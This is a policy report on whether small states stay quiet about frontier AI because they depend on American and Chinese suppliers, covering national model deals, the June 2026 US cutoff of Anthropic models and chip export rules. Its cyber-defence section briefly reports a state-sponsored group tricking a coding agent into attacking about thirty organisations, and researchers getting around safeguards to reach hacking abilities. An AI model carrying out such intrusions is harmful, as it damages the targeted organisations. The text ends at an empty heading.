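About 40% of the model projects now train from scratch, partly because governments fear that foreign providers will cut them off. Around two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Small models can still be useful. Switzerland, which has about nine million people, trained one called Apertus. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and it does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

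When the American order of June 2026 took effect, businesses that had built the two Anthropic models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Customers who used the models through other companies' clouds also lost access. Models that a country has already downloaded would keep running after a similar cutoff.

The cost of replacing a model depends heavily on how good the replacement must be. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a fine-tuned national model would cost less than ten million dollars. A model that took tens of millions to train in 2023 could be reproduced for less than ten million in 2026, because training methods and chips keep improving. But Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single frontier training run to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, on top of data centres and researchers that small states do not have. A small state can therefore afford to replace an older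 model, which may be enough for translation or office work, but it cannot replace the newest models.

### What small governments have signed

Estonia's AI Leap is one of the most thorough national programmes. In its pilot year it covered all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. The budget was €4 million, or roughly €160 per person, and half of it came from private partners. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes the students' application, which OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built on ChatGPT. A student who asks it for an essay on Greek gods first has to explain what the essay is for.

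OpenAI (2026) reported in May that its school version of ChatGPT "reaches" more than 20,000 Estonian students. Actual use was lower, at least early on. By March, two months after the application opened to them, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of those used it each week. Eurydice, a European network that reports on education systems, noted in November 2026 that the programme was expanding across general and vocational schools. Estonian teachers also have premium Google Gemini accounts, so the schools could cope with a dispute with OpenAI, but a second American supplier would help less in one with the US government.

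Iceland's trial was much smaller. Anthropic announced the pilot in November 2025, calling it "one of the world's first comprehensive national artificial intelligence education pilots" (Euronews, 2025). *Iceland’s AI Pilot in Education*, from ETUCE, a European federation of teachers' unions, reports that about 260 teachers got Anthropic's Claude and about 300 others got Gemini for a trial that ran until April 2026. Iceland's education directorate stressed that it was only a pilot.

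Malta's agreement could reach many more people but requires less of the state. OpenAI (2026) announced on 16 May that any citizen who completes an AI course from the University of Malta will get a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. After that year, people who have come to rely on ChatGPT Plus will have to pay for it or go without, unless the offer is extended.

Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic covers more of the government's work. The country has about 14 million people, too many to count as small here, but it worked with Singapore on the AI playbook for small states. In February 2026 it signed a three-year memorandum that Anthropic (2026) described as its first with an African government to cover several sectors. Rwanda's technology ministry says in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI* that the state's software developers will get access to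 Anthropic's tools and training. Anthropic will also support the plan to eliminate cervical cancer and efforts to reduce malaria and deaths in childbirth. This kind of agreement could make a state more dependent than free accounts for teachers would. A health service that sends its queries to Claude would stop working if Rwanda were cut off, although software that officials had already written with Claude's help would keep running.

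Laos, with nearly eight million people, has turned mainly to China. In February 2025 it agreed with the Chinese region of Guangxi to set up a joint AI centre, according to *Guangxi Joins Hands with ASEAN to Step into the AI Era* (2025) by KPL, the Lao state news agency. A Lao company and Chinese partners then developed a national language model. The model was still a prototype in October 2025, according to Vientiane Times' *Laos launches pioneering national AI system to fuel digital economy*, and opened to the public that December, according to the trade site Seetao's *Nanning announces AI cooperation between Guangxi and 8 ASEAN countries* (2025). One of the Chinese partners, China-ASEAN Information Harbor, also belongs to a group that agreed in February 2026 to study a national AI platform for health care, according to The Star's *Laos and China partner in study of AI use in healthcare*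 (2026).

Still, the Lao government does not seem to want China as its only supplier. In September 2026 it approved in principle an AI strategy for the next decade and stressed "neutrality in technological cooperation", according to *Лаос принял программу ускоренного развития спутниковых технологий и ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Российская газета.

### Growth, hoped for and measured

Governments describe these projects as important to their economies. Euronews (2025) reported that Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, said her country's "economic competitiveness" depends on preparing young people for AI. A Lao deputy minister said the national model was crucial for reducing development gaps and moving towards industrialisation. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has projected that AI could raise the region's GDP by up to 18% by 2030. A United Nations official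 repeated this figure to a Lao audience in UN in Lao PDR's *Remarks at Capacity Building Programme on AI Governance*.

An 18% gain over five years would add more than three percentage points to growth every year. That is a lot to expect in Laos, whose own draft AI strategy lists weak infrastructure, little data and a shortage of skills. The 18% is also an upper limit for a whole region, and Singapore is far better placed than Laos to benefit.

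There is much less evidence of results so far. Estonia's programme includes a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, but the programme's first-year figures cover only how many people used the tools. Findings on learning are due in late 2026. OpenAI says that more than nine in ten university educators who answered an early survey in Slovakia reported higher productivity, and that they saved around five hours a week. People who find a tool useful are more likely to use it and to answer questions about it, so the average educator may have saved less. The time saved also raises national income only if people use it productively.

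Some companies have clearer savings. Alteredverse, a Singaporean start-up that builds virtual worlds, estimates that using Alibaba's cloud has cut its costs by 70–80%. But this is one company's estimate, and the savings come more from cheap Chinese servers than from AI raising productivity.

For now, the claim that small states gain much from American and Chinese AI rests mostly on what those states expect to gain. If the trials disappoint, those expectations could fade, and that would weaken the argument that dependence stops governments from campaigning against frontier AI projects.

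### Cyber defence

States under a nuclear umbrella stayed out of the nuclear ban because they feared losing an ally's protection. Losing an AI application used in schools is less serious, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming a security matter too. If they are right, dependence on AI would be more like dependence on a nuclear umbrella, and small states would face more pressure to stay quiet.

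They argue first that the need for skilled labour used to limit how many cyberattacks anyone could mount, and that AI is removing that limit. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

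The same abilities help defenders find and fix security flaws. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. A government that lost access to the best models would lose this help, while its attackers could still use downloaded models or disguised commercial accounts.

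In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies had models attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance. The results suggest that a state relying on downloaded models would have noticeably weaker tools than one with full access, but that those tools would still be useful.

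Small states have reason to take cyberattacks seriously. In 2022 Costa Rica, a country of about five million people, declared a national emergency after a ransomware campaign against its government. But Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit ordinary neglect, such as unpatched software and default passwords. They also point out that much defensive work, including sorting logs and deciding what to patch first, does not need a frontier model. A ministry that cannot keep its software up to date would gain more from a few competent administrators than from early access to the newest model. For most small states, the security argument therefore concerns the next few years more than the present. It applies most to those with banks, ports and digital services worth attacking and enough experts to use advanced tools.

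### Who would lose most

Dependence is very uneven. Governments in 67 countries, about a third of the world's total, had a project in the CNAS index by mid-2026, and 40% of those countries had only one. Ten big spenders account for about 90% of the disclosed investment. The first projects in the Pacific and the Caribbean appeared only in 2026, in Papua New Guinea and the Dominican Republic, each with slightly more than ten million people. CNAS found none in the small island states around them. People and businesses in those states may well use ChatGPT, but their governments have invested little that a supplier could disrupt.

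Singapore, at the other end, has a high concentration of data centres, companies that run on foreign clouds and a state programme that builds on other countries' models. Its education ministry has also joined OpenAI's programme for schools. In a serious quarrel with the United States, Singapore would lose income and services it already has, but it would be better able than most small states to find and pay for substitutes.

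Laos ranks 125th out of 172 in an index of governments' readiness for AI (Orlowski, 2026, *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #5*). If its Chinese partners left tomorrow, it would lose training, technical help and possibly the upkeep of a national model that is barely a year old. Most farms, clinics and offices would carry on as before. Judging by present use alone, Laos would risk less by criticising Chinese AI companies than Singapore would by criticising American ones.

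But the Lao government also has future projects to consider. Orlowski's report, which draws on a meeting with officials and businesses in Vientiane, describes hopes of skipping stages of development and using the country's hydropower to run data centres for the region. Those plans need foreign chips, money and expertise, and Laos has few ways to get them. A minister who believes in the new strategy, which runs to 2035, might hesitate to offend a supplier over a health platform that is still a feasibility study.

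## Can a supplier state cut off access, and has it punished critics?

The United States and China can each cut off at least part of what they sell, and the United States did so in June 2026. But no state is known to have lost access to AI because it criticised AI development. The United States has punished foreign courts, governments and regulators that acted against its wishes on other matters, mostly with sanctions, tariffs and visa bans, and in 2025 its president also threatened to withhold chips. A small state that expects punishment for condemning a frontier AI project is therefore making a plausible guess based on disputes over other matters.

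### How control of a hub becomes a weapon

The standard account of this kind of power is *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect where most others already are. Banks, for instance, send payment messages through SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium, because other banks use it. A state with enough legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut someone out, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began searching SWIFT's records for terrorist money. In 2012, American pressure and a European regulation led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

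To do this, a state needs both the hub on its territory and the laws and agencies that let its officials give orders to the company running the hub.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that run them. The theory fits AI well but not perfectly, because a bank can hardly leave SWIFT unless other banks leave too, whereas a ministry can switch AI models on its own. AI has hubs mainly because frontier models cost so much to build. A supplier's leverage over a customer is therefore limited by how much better the best model is than the next best one the customer can still get.

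### Eighteen days in June 2026

At the start of June 2026, America's allies seemed to be gaining access to frontier models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic had just given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that the institutions numbered 200 and were using an early version to test for security flaws. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a related but more restricted model, to the general public.

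On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

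Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, Reuters reported in the Miami Herald. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the order to an American company's warning to senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and reach the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws that were already public, and that rival models could find them too.

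The order did not apply to most Americans, but Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody and left its other models running. In Farrell and Newman's terms, Washington had a working chokepoint but no panopticon, because nobody could see which users were foreign.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so foreign governments gained nothing from the exemption.

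OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on the same day and also restricted access to them. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were about twenty partners and that officials had approved each one. Winter-Levy and his co-authors go further and write that the government "barred" OpenAI from a public release. It is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI had a real choice. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* noted that the company objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default", which suggests that it was not enthusiastic about the restrictions.

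Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic in a letter dated 30 June, eighteen days after the first letter, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He explained that his department had assessed the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Foreign customers got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The government later dropped its restriction on OpenAI too.

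### How other governments reacted

The cut-off came just before a G7 summit. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, the German broadcaster DW reported. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. President Macron of France said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. He also said he had strongly urged the United States not to keep the best models to itself, and promised more money for French AI in case it did.

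Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was gentler. He told journalists that "nobody has done anything wrong" and that the lesson was to diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). More than 70% of Canada's exports go to the United States, and the trade agreement between the two countries was up for renewal. He may have chosen his words with that in mind, or he may have thought blaming Washington was beside the point.

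In Singapore, a member of parliament asked how the government would secure access to frontier models against further American restrictions, and how far behind the frontier the country could acceptably fall. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information replied on 7 July that this access was "helpful for specific use cases", such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026).

These governments wanted more frontier AI, on safer terms. None of them used the occasion to question whether companies should be building such models at all. The scare increased the demand for independence from American suppliers, but it did little to promote the idea of shaming them. An independent government could criticise more freely, but by then it might also be running its own frontier project.

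### What the June order proves

The US government needs only hours to cut off another country, even an ally, from a model that runs on American servers. It can also act with very little internal debate. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026), so diplomats had no guaranteed chance to argue for an ally.

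The legal basis for Lutnick's order was open to question. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet, without handing over the software itself, was not an export. Lutnick's order treated it as one. The order also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, and the law firm Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for applying that rule to all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit power over remote access, so even a defeat in court might only delay the next order.

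The order is weak evidence on whether Washington punishes critics, because it applied to friends and critics alike. Washington gave a security reason for the order, and the limits on OpenAI fit that reason because they came from the same worry about hacking. French users lost access to Fable before Macron complained, and they regained it when other foreigners did, two weeks after he called the Americans nationalist.

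The Trump administration had, however, been feuding with Anthropic for some time, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, described the order as an escalation of that "showdown". If the feud did influence Lutnick, the order was partly a reprisal after all, but against an American company rather than the foreign customers it affected. A small state might not find this reassuring, because it would mean that officials had used an export law to settle a quarrel.

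The order also shows what a reprisal could look like. Providers already refuse customers in countries such as Russia and North Korea, and blocking a country is much easier than checking every user's nationality. But a government could punish a critic less visibly. Once officials help decide who gets a new model first, as they did with GPT-5.6, they can leave a country's ministries off the list and give no reason, or cite "security". The critic would get the model a few months late and be unable to prove why. This is probably the most likely form of punishment and the hardest for researchers to find.

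But a supplier that uses its chokepoint gives its customers a reason to leave. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier models with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal for years, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, because it could not fully trust American assurances. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers reacted to the June order by looking for "less erratic sources". The risk of losing such customers should restrain Washington from cutting off France or Japan. It protects Fiji much less, because a provider would barely notice the lost revenue. The only real deterrent would be the alarm of other customers, and most of them could assume they were safe because they had not given such a speech.

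### The International Criminal Court and its email

The best evidence that the United States punishes foreigners who defy it, and that technology companies end up carrying out the punishment, comes from a case unrelated to AI. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against people working for the court, and its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. American companies may not provide services to people under such sanctions.

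That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official from its services and said it had been in contact with the court throughout, but denied ever ceasing or suspending services to the court itself. In both versions, Khan lost his account and the court kept its contract, but it remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own staff disconnected him.

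Other court officials had similar trouble. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that several American companies, including Amazon and PayPal, had closed his accounts. By that autumn the court was preparing to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, evidently in response to such problems.

This is very close to what a small state might fear. Washington disliked what an international body had done and put one of its officials on a sanctions list, and he lost a digital service he needed for his work. But the provocation was much greater than a speech or a vote about superintelligence would be. Khan had asked judges to order the arrest of a close ally's leader, and the warrant had legal force in more than 120 countries. The court is also not a state, and Washington targeted individuals. It could do the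 same to a foreign minister who led a campaign against American AI companies, which would harm the United States far less than cutting off her whole country.

### Retaliation over taxes and regulation

Canada planned to collect a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, backdated to 2022. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025, and most of the money would have come from American companies. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later Carney's government announced that it would drop the tax, and the talks resumed.

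This is a clear case of a government giving up a policy towards American technology companies under American pressure. However, the United States applied that pressure through trade, and Canada's access to technology was not at issue. The tax would also have cost the companies about two billion dollars, whereas condemning frontier AI projects would not directly cost them anything.

A case four months later comes closer to punishment for speech. The province of Ontario ran a television advertisement in the United States that used the voice of Ronald Reagan to criticise tariffs. Trump found it offensive, ended the trade talks again and said he would raise tariffs on Canada by another 10%. The threat covered the whole country, although it was a response to one province's public argument rather than to any tax or regulation on an American company.

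Trump has also threatened to withhold technology. In August 2025 he wrote publicly that countries would face higher tariffs, and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips, unless they removed digital taxes and rules that he considered discriminatory. No country appears to have lost chips because of its digital rules, but chips are among the goods that small states would least like to lose. That December, newspapers reported that Washington had paused a technology agreement with Britain that covered AI, partly out of frustration with Britain's digital tax. Britain lost closer cooperation for the time being but kept buying American AI as before.

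Also in December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. The best known was Thierry Breton, who as a European commissioner had championed the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on harmful content online. The others ran organisations that campaign against hate speech and disinformation. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, accused the five of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. None was a serving official, and a visa ban is a minor penalty compared with a trade war. But a campaign depends on a few energetic people who travel, and Washington had shown that it would target such people individually.

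Judging by these cases, Washington would probably respond in some way to a campaign that hurt American AI companies, but it is much less likely to cut off a country's AI over a speech. In most of the cases, the target had done something with legal or financial consequences, and Washington responded with tariffs, sanctions or visa restrictions. A small state faces the greatest risk if it goes beyond condemning frontier projects and taxes them, excludes them or refuses to host their data centres.

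The lack of cases in which a critic lost AI access is also weaker evidence than it seems that states can criticise the projects safely. Hardly any government has condemned them, so Washington has had few occasions to punish one for doing so, and the public would not see a quiet delay in a licence or an invitation.

### China's power over future models

China exports much of its AI as open-weight models, which Beijing cannot recall once released, but it can stop companies from releasing new ones. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, three leading developers. The talks covered the most capable models, both closed and open-weight, and some unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*.

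A formal proposal followed on 16 October. It would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services, and anything already public would be exempt. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. It took comments until 15 November and does not seem to have issued final rules.

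Companies had to begin registering certain transfers at once. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to Chinese state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. So far, the procedure has allowed models to be released and licensed abroad.

Lutnick's order stopped people from using models over the internet, whereas the Chinese proposal would leave such use alone and control the transfer of the technology itself. A small state that relied on both countries and lost access to American models could fall back on Chinese models it had already downloaded, but these would become outdated, and it would need Beijing's consent to replace them. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing might withhold that consent if, for example, someone had used a Chinese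 model to attack Chinese interests.

China has restricted trade because of things that foreigners said. In January 2026 it banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces, and its commerce ministry cited the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. In June it added controls on 20 Japanese entities, including a defence research institute, but the ministry's only stated reason was that they helped to strengthen Japan's military (MOFCOM 2026). In October 2025 it had put 14 foreign entities on its list of unreliable ones, accusing the group of malicious remarks about China, among other things. The 14 included TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes apart Chinese chips and publishes what it finds. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* records the listing alongside new controls on rare earths, metals that much of the electronics industry needs.

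Beijing tolerates very little on Taiwan and military technology, but it is unclear that it would treat a resolution about superintelligence the same way. It also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with small customers while Washington is frightening them. A Chinese academic quoted in *EU tech sovereignty may be 'illusion' as China, US dominate AI* (Wang, 2026) urged Beijing to make its products "indispensable" to middle powers. Following that advice would mean giving critics as well as friends generous access for now. If it worked, those customers would find it much harder to leave, and a later threat to cut them off would carry more weight than one made today.

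## How do chip export rules sort countries?

American export rules sort countries mainly by the risk that China will end up using chips sold there. The published criteria cover where chips go and who uses them, not what a government says about AI. Under the rules in force since November 2026, most small states can buy advanced chips without American approval. Export controls could still discourage criticism, because American officials have wide discretion over which countries need a licence and which applications succeed. A government that hopes to host large data centres has to consider how officials might use that discretion.

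### How an export licence works

An export licence is permission to send a particular product to a particular customer. A chip seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs most export controls. The seller must state what the product is, how many units the customer wants and what the customer will do with them. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments can also review the application. The government may approve it, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as inspections or limits on who can use the chips. The bureau also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Singapore can need an American licence.

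The Bureau of Industry and Security announces in advance whether it will presume approval, presume denial or judge case by case for each type of export license application. It can also change these policies. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The government had decided to allow sales, though the chip was as powerful as before.

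A 2018 law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security change its rules without prior notice or public comment, according to the agency's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The 2026 notice postponed until January 2027 a rule that would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

Officials choose which countries need a licence, how sceptically to review an application, what conditions to attach and, in practice, how long to take. The law generally keeps applications confidential, so outsiders rarely learn why one failed. Because the law allows controls for reasons of foreign policy as well as national security, an official who delayed a licence over a diplomatic dispute would not obviously be breaking it.

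### The three tiers of January 2025

Days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to sort every country. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere, then relaxed the requirement for some countries. People soon described the resulting groups as three tiers.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Their companies could generally buy the best chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. Five of the 18 are small: Denmark, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway.

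The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, and the bureau's default was to deny licenses for chip exports to them. It included China, Russia and Iran, along with a few small states such as Nicaragua and Eritrea.

All other countries were in the middle tier. NATO membership did not guarantee a better place, so Estonia and Iceland shared this tier with Fiji, Laos and Singapore. Each middle-tier country could buy at most 790 million of total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of chip performance, under ordinary licences up to the end of 2027. A government could double its cap by giving Washington assurances that it would protect the chips. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulation from that July, shows an empty list of countries that had done so, though by then governments had little reason to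 give such assurances.

The cap had exceptions. A customer could buy a modest number of chips each year without a licence, and companies that passed security vetting got separate, much larger allowances. A vetted company from the top tier could also place up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. A middle-tier government could therefore bring more computing power into the country by inviting a large American cloud company than by helping a local firm buy chips.

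The rule annoyed many of the countries it affected. The European Commission publicly objected that it split the EU's members between tiers, and Poland, which was in the middle tier, also complained. Nvidia opposed the rule too. In May 2025, amid these protests, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration argued, among other things, that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

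These protests are some evidence against anticipatory silence. Governments openly objected to an American decision about their own chip supply, and none is known to have lost chips for doing so. But they were asking to buy more American technology, and America's largest chip company agreed with them. A government that condemned the companies' frontier AI projects would not have that kind of support.

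### The rules since November 2026

The current rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect before public comment, on 19 November 2026. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

It removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the national caps. In their place it restores the older licence requirement for countries in the bureau's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Roughly, D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, such as Laos and Mongolia; D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, such as Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar; and D:5 covers countries under an American arms embargo.

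The rule also requires licences for five countries outside those groups: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau says this is because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that someone might pass the chips on to a forbidden user. The commerce secretary can add any other country after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence to send chips to their own data centres in the five countries, as long as the required reports are filed.

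Another control applies to data centres anywhere in the world. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but they could rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 Commerce Department advisory opinion that left rented computing power outside export controls.

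A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster point out that an operator cannot escape the limit by spreading a customer across several sites, because linked data centres count together. It also cannot buy chips for local customers and later switch them to Chinese customers without a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit must get a licence within 90 days to continue. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

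Nobody enforced the Diffusion Rule's caps, so little has changed in practice for most small states. Estonia, Iceland, Malta and Fiji need no licence for advanced chips unless the chips will serve restricted customers. Singapore is the only small state among the five newly listed countries.

### How many chips the limits allow

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or 15,824.

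Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) estimated the allowance for a vetted middle-tier company at 320,000 advanced chips. The rule set the allowance at 5,064 million total processing performance (TPP), or 15,825 per chip, so the law firm was evidently counting Nvidia H100s. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
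| Purchases without a licence, per customer per year (2025 rule) | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Middle-tier country's cap to the end of 2027 (2025 rule) | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| Vetted company's allowance in one country by 2027 (2025 rule) | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 140,700 |
| Compute for restricted customers before a licence is needed (2026 rule) | 12 million | 758 | 333 |

The old national cap would have hurt few small states. At the $30,000 to $50,000 per chip that Woodward and Rogoyski give for a large cluster, the 49,900 H100s it allowed would cost about $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, more than Fiji would ever have spent. Even without a licence, one Fijian ministry could have bought $51 million worth of chips a year. The cap mattered to countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which wanted to host data centres for a whole region.

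The new limit on serving Chinese companies is much lower. It equals about 95 servers with eight H100s each, less than 1% of a cluster for frontier work. A small country that doesn't plan to train its own models could reach it by renting space to one large Chinese customer. This could complicate Laos's plans for regional data centres, since its closest AI partners are Chinese. Laos needs American licences for advanced chips regardless of this limit.

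### What the rules reward

Washington most clearly wants other governments to help keep chips away from China. The bureau warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the new rule. It lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system among the possible consequences. A government can reduce this risk by inspecting data centres, checking who owns their customers and prosecuting smugglers.

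Suppliers have begun to ask for the same thing. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, more than a week before the government published its rule (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A small state's cloud company might therefore have to turn away Chinese customers to satisfy its supplier, even where the law would let it keep them.

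Under the exemption for American companies, an American cloud company can now bring chips into Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. The exemption may reduce smuggling, since American companies are easier for Washington to supervise. It also gives the five countries a reason to let American companies run more of their data centres, which would make them more dependent on the United States.

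The United Arab Emirates, with about eleven million people, shows how much a government can gain by accepting American conditions. Its main AI company, G42, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment as it sought American partners. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In May 2025 the two countries announced plans for a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to bring its national security regulations closer to America's, with strong protections against diversion, and to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

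That November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42, provided the company met strict security and reporting requirements. Even at the B200's rating, 35,000 chips come to 1.26 billion TPP, well above the old cap for a whole middle-tier country. The published conditions concern Chinese links, security and investment, and none restricts what Emirati officials may say about AI. The Emirates wants to be an AI power itself, which is enough to explain its silence about superintelligence.

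Washington has also put export controls into trade agreements. In October 2025 Malaysia agreed to align itself with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them, and Cambodia accepted a comparable clause the same day. Three small states, El Salvador, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, made looser promises to cooperate on export controls in trade frameworks announced that November. The signed texts show what Washington asks for, even if later disputes leave their legal force in doubt.

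These clauses concern trade rather than speech, but another of Malaysia's promises could affect some forms of campaigning. Malaysia agreed to consult the United States before entering a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests. That promise might cover a treaty restricting imports of AI services, which some opponents of superintelligence have proposed, but it would not cover a speech at the United Nations.

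Cooperation does not reliably earn better treatment, however. Malaysia was on the list of five about a year after it promised to align with American controls. Singapore was on it too, even though *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Singaporean government was already investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company suspected of helping China get Nvidia chips. American officials may have thought that neither government was doing enough, or the size of the region's chip trade may have mattered more than anything its governments did.

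### The five countries and the nuclear ban

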